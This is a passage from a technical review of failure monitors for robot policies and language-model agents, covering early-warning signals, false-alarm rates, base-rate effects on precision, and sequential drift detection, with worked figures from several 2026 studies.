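A robot's surroundings may look normal right up to the movement that ruins the task. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) therefore tries to predict what the robot's cameras will record after the planned movement. One network learns from successful and failed attempts to score the risk in the current image. A second predicts the first network's internal features after the movement, and the method scores the risk in those predicted features the same way. An alarm sounds if either score is too high.

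They compared their monitor, ReAP, with FIPER on ten long simulated tasks, using the robot models OpenVLA and π0. They report balanced accuracy, the average time of the alarm (counting a missed failure as 1, the end of the attempt) and a time-weighted accuracy:

time-weighted accuracy = ½ × (1 − average alarm time + share of successes left alone)

The separate rates can be calculated from these figures. For FIPER with OpenVLA, the time-weighted accuracy was 0.559 and the average alarm time was 0.812, so the share of successful attempts with no alarm was 2 × 0.559 − (1 − 0.812) = 0.93, which means the alarm sounded in about 7% of them. The other entries come from the same kind of calculation and are approximate.

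| Robot model | Monitor | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Time of correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | FIPER | 69% | 7% | 73% |
| OpenVLA | ReAP | 81% | 27% | 17% |
| π0 | FIPER | 85% | 12% | 43% |
| π0 | ReAP | 78% | 5% | 22% |

With OpenVLA, FIPER had the highest balanced accuracy of the monitors tested, but its correct alarms came almost three quarters of the way through the attempt, compared with 30% in its original tests. ReAP's alarms came far earlier but interrupted about four times as many successful attempts. With π0, ReAP was earlier and raised fewer false alarms, but it missed more failures.

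ReAP had one advantage in the comparison: it learned from failed attempts, while FIPER needs only successful ones. An alarm 17% of the way through the attempt may also mean that the network had recognised a task the robot often fails, rather than an approaching mistake.

Looking ahead did little by itself to make alarms earlier. With OpenVLA, the network that predicts the future had an average alarm time of 0.41, compared with 0.45 for the network that scores the current image. With π0, both were at about 0.46. Using the two networks together lowered the times to 0.33 with OpenVLA and 0.40 with π0, so much of the benefit came from having two chances to raise the alarm.

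### Tests on physical robots

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) tested FIPER's entropy signal on six physical tasks, with about 80 attempts per task and policy. The two policies were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for three of the tasks. This measure combines precision and recall over all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1.

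| Task | X-VLA: entropy | X-VLA: VLA-FAIL | π0.5: entropy | π0.5: VLA-FAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Drawer | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

Entropy was a good signal of failure for one model and a poor one for the other, even on the same task. Some of the difference may come from how often each model failed, because the area under the curve tends to be higher when failures are common. But on the drawer task with π0.5, VLA-FAIL's area was more than twice entropy's on the same attempts, so the failures were at least partly detectable.

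VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either of two signals is high. The first is the distance between the policy's internal features and those from its training data. The second is how much the robot's plan changes each time it replans. If a robot plans ten movements and carries out five before planning again, the last five movements of the old plan cover the same period as the first five of the new one, so the monitor compares them. It divides the difference by the speed of the movement, because a 1 cm change matters more when a robot is placing a block than when it is swinging its arm across the table.

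A single change of plan can be harmless, so the monitor smooths the consistency score:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest difference

Smoothing delays the alarm. If the difference jumps and stays high, the score takes seven planning rounds to rise by half as much. The feature distance needs no smoothing, and Seligmann and colleagues rely on it for early warnings.

Both signals add very little computation because they mostly use numbers the robot already produces. By contrast, the entropy signal required 32 sampled plans at every step, which was too slow for real-time use with these models, so the researchers computed it afterwards from recordings.

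Researchers disagree about which signals are needed to warn of a robot's failure. *ActProbe* (2026) reports that two signals from the planned movements, their consistency over time and their size, are sufficient when a small trained network processes them. But a robot can fail even when its plans are consistent, for example by repeatedly pushing at a stuck drawer. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, therefore combines a consistency check with a vision-language model that checks whether the robot is making progress on the task. Agia tested the combination on simulated tasks and on a physical robot that tucks in chairs. Römer and colleagues object that checks using vision-language models are slow and give a warning only once the mistake is visible.

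## Can a language-model agent's failure be seen before it finishes?

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads its task, chooses an action such as a web search or a shell command, reads the result and chooses again, until it gives an answer or runs out of steps. Each action and its result make a step, and the full sequence of steps is a run. A run can go on for dozens of steps and still fail, so an early warning could save a lot of computation, and it might also stop the agent before it deletes or sends something.

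### Readings from a run in progress

The simplest signal is the agent's stated confidence, a number from 0 to 100 that engineers instruct it to write alongside each action. Unlike a classifier's confidence, this number is text that the model writes, like the rest of its reply.

Engineers can also look at the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. Perplexity uses the same formula as the surprise score in the section on disagreement, but with the model's own probabilities. If an agent writes three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the perplexity is 2.4, as if it had chosen each token from 2.4 equally likely options. Entropy also takes into account the probabilities of tokens the model could have written but didn't.

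Another common signal is agreement across repeated runs. If an agent does the same task eight times and gives six different answers, most of them must be wrong. But the answers can't be compared until the runs finish, which is too late for an early warning, and this method takes eight times as much computation. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey built around 120 papers, adds that some runs can't be repeated. If the first run deletes a file, the second starts without it.

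Lin and colleagues show that multiplying the confidence of the separate steps can give the wrong chance of success for a run, even if every step is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a run has two steps that each succeed half the time, so multiplying gives 25%. If both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the run actually succeeds 50% of the time, but if one needs heads and the other needs tails, it never succeeds.

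### Confidence during long research tasks

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested how early these signals can predict failure. They used five open models with between 27 billion and 1 trillion parameters, because they needed the full token probabilities. The agents could search Google and read web pages, with a limit of 80 tool calls. The tasks came from three benchmarks:

- **BrowseComp:** 200 questions whose answers are hard to find online. Runs took 32 steps on average, and 32% succeeded.
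- **BrowseComp-zh:** 289 similar questions in Chinese, with 21 steps on average and 50% success.
- **Humanity's Last Exam:** 157 expert-level questions without images, with 14 steps on average and 34% success.

Each model attempted each question eight times, for a total of nearly 26,000 runs. Another language model compared the final answers with the correct ones. To see how the signals changed over time, Li and colleagues cut off each run of at least 11 steps at 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of its length. At each point, they computed the AUROC for all 15 pairings of model and benchmark and averaged the results.

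At the end of a run, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85. It did better than perplexity and entropy, and usually better than agreement across the eight runs. But halfway through a run, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% of the run none had reached 0.70.

Li and colleagues raised the AUROC at the halfway point from 0.60 to 0.62 by using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest. They also trained three kinds of classifier on five signals together, but none did better than stated confidence alone at any point. The signals probably all lacked the same information, so combining them could not supply it.

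The table below shows how an alarm with an AUROC of 0.60 would perform. Li and colleagues report the precision and recall. The share of successes flagged is calculated from these and the average failure rate of 62%, and it is approximate because the published figures are averages over the 15 pairings.

| Time of check | Alarm if confidence is below | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
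| Halfway | 80% | 62% | 48% |
| Halfway | 90% | 96% | 88% |
| End | 80% | 46% | 4% |
| End | 90% | 76% | 17% |

The halfway alarm at 90% catches nearly every failure, but only because it goes off in nearly every run.

The wording of the confidence question does not seem to explain the weak early results. The main instruction asked how likely the next action was to bring back useful information, not whether the final answer would be right. Li and colleagues also tried two versions that asked about the final answer, using one model and two benchmarks, and found the same pattern.

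Agents in a puzzle game were also slow to recognise failure. *BAGEN* (2026) asked models playing Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, whether they could still finish within their budget. In runs that eventually failed, the models still answered yes more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this share fell sharply only in the last fifth.

### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute this to path switching, in which agents often abandon one line of search and start another. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters with a Nobel-winning pupil, and then combined the two. Its stated confidence fell from 70% to 55% over these four searches. The next page it opened was about the right man, and its confidence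 rose to 85% and then 95%. An alarm at the fourth step would have stopped the agent just before it found the answer.

A program counted such switches by searching the runs for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". In 200 runs that people also marked by hand, almost every switch the program found was real, but it missed about a quarter of the real ones. It found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of BrowseComp-zh runs and 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam.

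Confidence had little relation to the final result in the five steps before an agent's last switch, with a rank correlation below 0.15. By five steps after the switch, the correlation had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5. Hard questions might cause both more switching and less informative confidence, so Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on BrowseComp questions of similar difficulty, using the model GLM-4.7:

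| Questions | Runs with a switch | AUROC one step before the last switch | AUROC five steps after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 95% | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Medium | 86% | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Easy | 64% | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Difficulty therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the steps after the last switch are closer to the end, when the agent has read more and may already have an answer, so confidence might have become more informative by then even without a switch. Early confidence was also weak on Humanity's Last Exam, where the program found no switch in most runs. Path switching is probably part of the reason, but an experiment that prevented agents from switching would be a better test. An engineer can't use the last switch as a cue, because nobody knows at the time that it is the last.

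Command-line work gives some further support. Unlike a web search, a shell command can overwrite a file, so an early mistake is harder to recover from. Li and colleagues ran three of the models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Using the same detector, they found a switch in only half of the runs. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence.

| Model | Research, halfway | Research, end | Command line, halfway | Command line, end |
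|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.56 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.67 | 0.82 | – | – |

For all three models, confidence halfway through a run was clearly more useful on command-line tasks than on research tasks. The weak early results on research tasks therefore may not apply to agents in general.

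An outside observer can also detect signs of failure that the agent's stated confidence doesn't reflect. Li and colleagues had a second model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs in progress and look for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, the observer's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence. By the end, stated confidence did better, at 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the observer. This was a small test with one pair of models, but it suggests that an agent's behavior may give an earlier warning than its stated confidence.

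### Trying again after a doubtful answer

A warning at the end can still be useful if the agent can start again. Li and colleagues compared two existing ways of acting on low confidence. AUQ pauses the agent whenever its confidence drops below 80% during the run and makes it reconsider its plan. BrowseConf-Neg lets the agent finish, then restarts it if its final confidence is below 90%, with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong. The agent can make up to ten attempts this way.

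Starting again gave higher accuracy than AUQ for about the same total number of steps, with both models and on all three benchmarks. This is good practical evidence for waiting, at least in research tasks. But the experiment compared two complete methods, so AUQ may have done worse partly because reconsidering a plan didn't help, not only because its alarms were poor. Starting again also can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending the wrong email.

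### Two studies with much earlier warnings

In *TRACER*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report far better early detection. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini on τ²-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline, a shop or a phone company, and a second language model plays the customer.

Their method, TRACER, gives every step a risk score, which is the highest of four readings after weighting:

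- how improbable the model found the content words in the message
- how closely the agent is repeating one of its recent messages
- how far a tool's result differs in meaning from the agent's request
- how far the customer's reply differs in meaning from the agent's message.

TRACER then combines the average risk of the riskiest steps with the highest risk at any single step, because one bad step can ruin a run. Suppose a run has 18 steps with a risk of 0.1 and two with risks of 0.9 and 0.7. Its plain average is 0.17, the same as for a run with a risk of 0.17 at every step. If TRACER averages the top two steps and gives equal weight to that average and the maximum, the first run scores 0.85 and the second 0.17.

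Over complete runs, TRACER's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.81, higher than all four alternatives in each of the nine pairings of model and business. TRACER also raised an alarm in 72% of GPT-4.1 mini's failed runs in the shop before a fifth of the run was over. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 68% for the airline and 97% for both the shop and the phone company.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, predicted failure from the first tool call alone. Their agents answered questions by searching a small collection of Wikipedia pages, taking at most eight steps. In some runs the search worked normally. In others, the researchers replaced the results with unrelated paragraphs or restricted them to pages on a similar topic that didn't contain the answer.

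The predictor was a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. It used the word overlap between the question, the search and the first result, the length of each text, and the number of hedging words. On questions not used to fit it, the AUROC was 0.80 for a Qwen model and 0.85 for a Llama model. Without the runs that had unrelated paragraphs, the easiest cases, the AUROC was still 0.75 and 0.76.

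Agents failed more often when they hedged more in their first step. They often wrote as if they were unsure but followed the misleading page anyway.

### Do the results conflict?

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, mainly because Tayebati and colleagues counted early alarms only in runs that failed and reported no false alarm rate for these alarms. By that count, an alarm that went off at the start of every run would score better than TRACER.

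The whole-run AUROC gives a rough idea of how many false alarms there were. A ROC curve plots recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold. If it has the usual bowed shape, then at any threshold

recall − false alarm rate ≤ 2 × AUROC − 1

For Gemini 2.5 Pro in the shop, the AUROC was 0.673, so the share of failures caught can exceed the share of successful runs flagged by at most 34.6 percentage points. An alarm that caught 97% of failures would therefore go off in at least 63% of successful runs. For GPT-4.1 mini, with an AUROC of 0.689 and 72% of failures caught, the alarm would go off in at least 34% of successful runs. Both minimums depend on the early score separating failures from successes no better than the score for the whole run, which is likely but not certain.

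Li and colleagues' data also show impressive early detection when counted in the same way, but their halfway alarm at 90% confidence flagged about 88% of successes as well as 96% of failures. TRACER may well do better, but the published figures aren't enough to tell how much better.

The first-step predictor is a different case, because AUROC takes false alarms into account. It probably succeeded because of the experiment's design. The Qwen agent's average score was 44.8 out of 100 with working search and 4.7 when the search returned unrelated paragraphs, so whether the search had been sabotaged decided most of the outcomes. The first result often revealed the sabotage. The predictor could be useful for detecting a broken tool, but its success doesn't show that an agent's ordinary mistakes are visible so early.

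Zhang and colleagues also tested runs in which only the first search was misleading and later ones worked. The agents mostly recovered, with an average score of 39.1, and the predictor's AUROC fell to 0.516, almost exactly chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that early signs stop predicting the result when an agent can recover, which fits the path-switching explanation. But the AUROC could also have dropped because every run in this test began with the same kind of bad result, so the predictor could no longer use the difference it had learned between working and sabotaged search.

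| | Task | Run length | Chance to recover | Early result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Web research | 14 to 32 steps on average | Good | AUROC 0.60 halfway | About 48% when catching 62% of failures |
| Tayebati and colleagues | Customer service | Varies | Lower, since actions can change orders or bookings | 68% to 97% of failures flagged in the first fifth, in the four published cases | Not reported |
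| Zhang and colleagues | Questions with sabotaged search | At most 8 steps | Poor, unless search starts working again | AUROC 0.80 to 0.85 after one step | Included in the AUROC |

A fairer test sets the false alarm rate first and then measures how early the alarms come. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *PrefixGuard* on four agent benchmarks, including τ²-bench and TerminalBench. They trained a small neural network on records of earlier runs to recognize which sequences of actions and tool results tended to end in failure. They then used successful runs to set the alarm threshold, aiming for a false alarm rate of 10%.

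The monitor caught between 56% and 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. Its average lead was 0.15 to 0.39, compared with 0.03 to 0.12 for the baselines, whose alarms came just before the end. This is much better evidence for early warning than TRACER's, but the warnings come after the first fifth of the run.

Two things could make PrefixGuard look better than it would be in use. The 10% limit holds only on average, so the actual rate in a given test can be higher. And if runs of the same task were in both the training and the test data, the network may have partly learned which tasks are hard. To use PrefixGuard, an engineer would need many labelled runs of similar tasks. When Huang and colleagues asked a general language model to judge the risk without such training, it did far worse.

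A benchmark's success labels can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues checked retail customer-service runs against five rules for using tools and found violations in 21 of the 265 runs that the benchmark had marked as successful. A monitor trained on those labels would learn to treat the 21 runs as safe.

### How much does the step count explain?

Li and colleagues measure time as a share of the finished run, as do Tayebati and colleagues. Nobody knows this share while an agent is working, because a run at step 15 may be halfway through or about to end. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results by step number or by the share of a fixed budget, and comparing every signal with a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far.

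An agent's step count can be hard to beat as a predictor of failure. Lin and colleagues tested it on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. Successful runs tend to finish early, while failing ones continue towards the limit, so a run still going at step 40 will probably fail. With readings from all steps pooled, the step count had an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.77 for Llama-3.1-8B. The agent's stated confidence reached only 0.53 for Qwen. For Llama it was 0.29, so higher confidence usually went with failure.

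However, the step count can't give early warning of failure, because at step 10 every run has the same count. It is useful as a check on other signals. TRACER includes the risk of the riskiest step so far, which can't fall as a run gets longer. If failed runs are longer, part of TRACER's whole-run AUROC could come from length alone. The product of step confidences also depends on length, since each new step makes it smaller. On the Qwen runs, the product ranked readings about as well as the step count did.

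Lin and colleagues got a different result on a short task, question answering on HotpotQA with a limit of six steps. Most runs by one of the two models took exactly three steps. The step count had an AUROC of 0.56 with Qwen2.5-32B and 0.50, which is chance level, with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stated confidence did somewhat better. An engineer would have to test both signals on each new task.

In all four tests, the agents became more overconfident as the runs went on. The table shows their stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

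| Task | Model | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-32B | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| HotpotQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-9B | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| ALFWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | +30.1 | +83.2 |

The late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 readings, but the direction is the same everywhere. Successful runs drop out as they finish, so the success rate among the remaining runs falls, and the agents' confidence doesn't fall enough to match. A single average over all steps would hide this late overconfidence, because early underconfidence can cancel it out.

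This is compatible with Li and colleagues' good results at the end of a run. Their agents were overconfident too. In the runs followed over time, mean confidence was 77% halfway and 65% at the end, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. Compared with the first 70% of the run, however, final confidence was 15 points higher in successful runs and 6 points lower in failed ones, which was enough to rank the runs well.

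### Early mistakes and late evidence

An early alarm can work only if signs of failure appear before the run ends. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate how relevant each turn of a failed run was to the failure. The runs came from five benchmarks, three of conversations and two of agents performing tasks. Only 5% to 11% of turns received a high rating, and the first of these came, on average, between 59% and 84% of the way through the run.

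This makes monitors hard to train. The label shows that a run failed but not where, so the usual method marks every turn of a failed run as a sign of failure, including greetings such as "Hello, how can I help?". Baidya and colleagues added a network that learns from the final outcomes alone which turns matter. On customer-support conversations, the best accuracy rose from 70% to 81%. The network's evidence was more accurate than the usual predictions but came much later, so they let the operator choose how much accuracy to give up for an earlier alarm.

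But mistakes can happen long before the evidence of them becomes obvious. ALFWorld's built-in planner calculates how many actions remain to reach the goal, and Lin and colleagues counted any action that increased this number as an error. In runs with an error, the first one came 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama, and the agents' average confidence in that action was about 85%. In Baidya and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, the first highly rated turn came 69% of the way through. Although the two studies used different agents and definitions, the gap is large.

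In about 60% of runs with an error, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error. Yet only 10% of Qwen's runs with an error and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agents used up recovering. Harder tasks probably also lead to more errors, so the errors may not have caused all of these failures.

The planner is the most useful part of this experiment for building an error profile because it shows when a run first goes wrong, which a final label does not. Engineers with a similar simulator could train a monitor on the first mistakes and measure how soon it raises an alarm after each one.

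Even then, the operator would need to know whether stepping in would help. Two runs may both have a 70% risk of failure, one because the agent has misread a vague request and the other because it has already deleted the only copy of a file. Asking the user to clarify could rescue the first run, but the agent cannot recover the file in the second. Lin and colleagues therefore argue that monitors should estimate how much an intervention would improve the result, which requires experiments that interrupt some runs and let similar ones continue.

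## How often would the alarm be wrong?

When failures are rare, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. The best monitor that Grewal and colleagues tested, an ensemble of 50 driving models, caught 94% of failures on average. Suppose a monitor with that recall checks a car once a second and has a false alarm rate of 1%, and that 1 in 1,000 of these one-second windows leads to a failure. An hour has 3,600 windows:

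- About 3.6 windows lead to a failure. The monitor raises an alarm in 94% of them, which makes 3.4 correct alarms.
- The other 3,596.4 windows are trouble-free. The monitor raises an alarm in 1% of them, which makes 36 false alarms.

Only 3.4 of about 39 alarms are right, a precision of 8.6%. In general,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of windows that lead to a failure, r is recall and f is the false alarm rate. The table gives the precision when recall is 94%.

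| Windows that lead to a failure | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.6% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 8.6% |

One failure in 1,000 windows means a failure every 17 minutes, which is far too often for a car on a public road. If failures occur in one window in 100,000, or about once every 28 hours, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would give more than 1,000 false alarms for each correct one. Counting every window exaggerates the nuisance, though, because a driver would experience ten alarms in a row as one.

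### Tests with too many failures

Recall is calculated only from failures and the false alarm rate only from successes, so adding failures to a test changes neither. It does raise precision, which depends on the proportion of cases that are failures. Grewal and colleagues report a precision of 96% for the ensemble of 50, but they measured it on simulations chosen to include many failures.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests a detector for failing language-model agents and acknowledges this problem. The detector's precision was 97% to 99%, but 144 of the 165 test runs had failed, so an alarm that went off in every run would have had a precision of 87%. Suppose a detector catches half of all failures and has a false alarm rate of 10%. On those 165 runs, it would give 72 correct alarms and about two false ones, a precision of 97%. If only 5%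 of runs failed, its precision would be 21%.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured the effect with one detector on three datasets. In two of them, 100% and 82% of cases were of the kind the detector looks for, and its precision averaged 95.5%. In the third, only 10.5% of cases were, and precision fell to 18.3%. The formula above predicted 17.7%.

Engineers can correct a test result for the real failure rate by reweighting the counts, as *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) does. Suppose a test has 100 failures and 100 trouble-free windows, and the monitor gives 94 correct alarms and one false one, a precision of 99%. If the real failure rate is 1 in 1,000, failures are 0.002 times as common as in the test and trouble-free windows are 1.998 times as common. The 94 correct alarms then count as 0.19 and the false one as 2.0, so precision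 falls to 8.6%.

However, one false alarm in 100 windows is weak evidence about the false alarm rate. The 95% interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so the corrected precision could be anywhere from 2% to 79%. A useful test needs far more trouble-free windows than failures, but trouble-free windows are easy to collect in a simulator. The correction also assumes that the false alarm rate stays the same after deployment, but SelfOracle's more than doubled when the light and weather changed.

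### Testing every day

Monitors that check for changes in the input data can also raise frequent false alarms because they run many tests. Suppose a lender tests 14 inputs every day, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. The lender would get false alarms on about 15 days of a 30-day month in which nothing had changed.

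The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 14 tests, each gets 5%/14, or 0.36%, which keeps the chance of a false alarm on any one day below 5%. But over 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 78%.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five detectors for 30 simulated days on census records with 14 inputs. The detectors were the population stability index, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a classifier trained to tell old data from new, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD). MMD and LSDD both compare whole cases. Each day's batch came from the same data as the reference set, so every alarm was false. In a second experiment, Singh gradually shifted people's ages by 5 to 20 years. The figures are averages over five repetitions.

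| Detector | False alarm days, 50 people a day | False alarm days, 200 people a day | Days caught, 5-year shift | Days caught, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability index | 30 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The stability index gave a false alarm every day with batches of 50 people and almost never with batches of 250 or more. Its threshold was 20% at every batch size, but small batches vary more by chance. With ten bands and a large reference set, the index averages roughly 9/n for a batch of n people when nothing has changed. That is 18% for 50 people and 4.5% for 200. With 50 people and 14 inputs, the index will almost certainly exceed 20% for at least one input.

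MMD never raised an alarm, so it gave no false alarms but also missed every shift. It may have missed them because it compared all 14 inputs at once and only one had changed. An engineer who chose a detector by its false alarms alone would have picked MMD.

Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms and made the detectors less sensitive, but the paper's tables support neither claim. All three detectors tested with the correction have the same false alarm counts and standard deviations with and without it at all ten batch sizes. The table for shifted ages has no corrected results. The paper also gives 0.05/14 as about 0.007, when it is 0.0036.

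The "standard" Kolmogorov–Smirnov test may already have included a correction for running 14 tests, because without one it should have given false alarms on far more than 0.2 days. MMD and LSDD don't need this correction because each runs a single test on all the inputs together.

### Betting against the model

Engineers can't apply a simple Bonferroni correction to a monitor that will run indefinitely, because they don't know how many tests it will make. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) recomputed an ordinary statistical bound with a 10% chance of error as data arrived, up to 1,000 observations, without correcting for the repeated checks. The share of runs with at least one false alarm soon passed 10%. Dividing the 10% among an endless series of checks, with less for each later one, keeps the chance of any false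 alarm within 10% but makes real harm harder to detect.

Sequential tests stay valid however often engineers look at the results. One way to understand them is to imagine someone betting that the model has got worse. Suppose a model may have an error rate of up to 10%, and the bettor starts with $1. Every time a label arrives, the bettor's money is multiplied by 1.9 if the model was wrong and by 0.9 if it was right. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is

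0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1

so the game is fair. The alarm sounds if the bettor ever reaches $20.

If the model is fine, the chance that the bettor ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. In a fair game, a bettor who starts with $1 and stops at $20 ends with at most $1 on average, and a higher chance of reaching $20 would push that average above $1. This limit, known as Ville's inequality, holds for the whole game, so checking more often doesn't raise the risk of a false alarm above 1 in 20. The bettor typically reaches $20 after about 70 cases if the error rate is 20%, and after about 25 if it is 30%.

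Podkopaev and Ramdas use this kind of mathematics to compute a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment. The alarm sounds when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the old error rate plus a tolerance that the engineers choose. In one test, they altered handwritten digits in several ways and set the tolerance at ten percentage points. The alarm sounded consistently only when they moved the digits within the image, which to a person looks like the mildest change. It did not sound for alterations that did little harm to accuracy.

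Their method needs labels, which can come late, but that delays the alarm. An error rate averaged since deployment also reacts slowly to a failure after a long good period. If a model has a 10% error rate for 10,000 cases and then a 30% error rate, the average takes another 3,333 cases to reach 15%.

One remedy is to start a new $1 bet at every step, so that some bets begin just after the change and have no earlier losses to recover. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, add up the money from all the bets:

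new total = (1 + old total) × latest multiplier

Because new money keeps coming in, the total will eventually cross any threshold by chance, so the method guarantees a minimum average time to a false alarm. With a threshold of $1,000 and one check a day, that minimum is 1,000 days if the bets are exactly fair. Zhou and colleagues estimate what is fair from earlier data, so their guarantee is approximate, but in their tests 30 earlier cases were enough.

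The bettor may also change what it bets on as data arrive, for example from blurred images to dark ones. On three text and image datasets, one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, this approach detected shifts faster than a fixed measure with the same level of false alarms. The method needs no labels, but it tests for any shift, harmful or not.

### Betting without labels

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replaced the labels in Podkopaev and Ramdas's method with a second model that predicts the first model's errors. The second model is usually not very accurate, so they don't rely on the exact size of its predictions. Instead, they use old labelled data to find a cut-off for the predicted error above which at least 80% of cases actually have large errors. After deployment, they track the share of cases above the cut-off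 and raise the alarm when a lower bound based on this share exceeds a limit.

In tests on thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version, which averages the predicted errors, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. A more realistic test used models trained to predict income in one US state in 2014 and applied them to other states and later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The simpler version detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

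The comparison on artificial shifts probably favors the new method, because Amoukou and colleagues judged each version by its own definition of harm. Of the 7,273 shifts, 2,971 were harmful by the new method's definition, but only 1,218 were by the simpler version's. With fewer harmful shifts to find, a larger share of the simpler version's alarms would be false even if both versions worked equally well.

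The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the share of cases that the second model flags although their errors are small does not rise after deployment. A harmless but unfamiliar change, like the white conveyor belt in the parcel warehouse, could break this assumption. Amoukou and colleagues found that it held for about half of their shifts, and that in the other half the share often rose by less than one percentage point. This is reassuring, but they needed labels to check it. Like other label-free monitors, this one can also miss concept shift if the inputs stay the same.

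A few true labels can remove the need for this kind of assumption. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses another model to label most cases and a few true labels to correct for that model's mistakes. Suppose the other model's labels give an error rate of 12% on the cases without true labels. On the cases with true labels, they give 10%, but the real rate is 14%. The corrected estimate is 12 + (14 − 10) = 16%.

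In a test with increasingly noisy images, the model's error passed the tolerated level at step 600. With one true label and 15 substitute labels per step, the alarm came at about step 760, compared with 800 for true labels alone. A label-free monitor never raised an alarm. Most of the benefit therefore came from having some true labels, and the substitute labels added only a modest gain.

These guarantees limit the chance of a false alarm for each model, so the base rate still matters to a firm with many models. Suppose a firm monitors 200 models with a 5% limit, 20 of them get worse, and the monitor detects 80% of those. The firm would get 16 correct alarms and up to nine false ones, so at least 64% of its alarms would be correct. This is much better than the car's 8.6%, because each model has one small chance of a false alarm over its whole lifetime, while the car has a new one every second.

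### When a correct alarm makes things worse

Even a correct alarm can lead to the wrong action. In *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, Vaquet and Hinder (2026) studied models that learn continuously from labelled data. For each of four artificial tasks, they generated 500 streams of 1,000 cases, each with one sudden change near the middle. Whenever a detector raised an alarm, the model discarded what it had learned and started again.

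Resetting the model clearly helped on the task where the change was severe. On SEA, a task with a mild change, streams with a correct alarm had higher error than streams where the model just kept learning. Resetting the model throws away knowledge that may still be mostly right. More false alarms went with higher error in 26 of 36 combinations of task, model and detector, and with lower error in only two. More correct alarms also went with higher error in 12 of the 14 combinations that showed a clear relationship.

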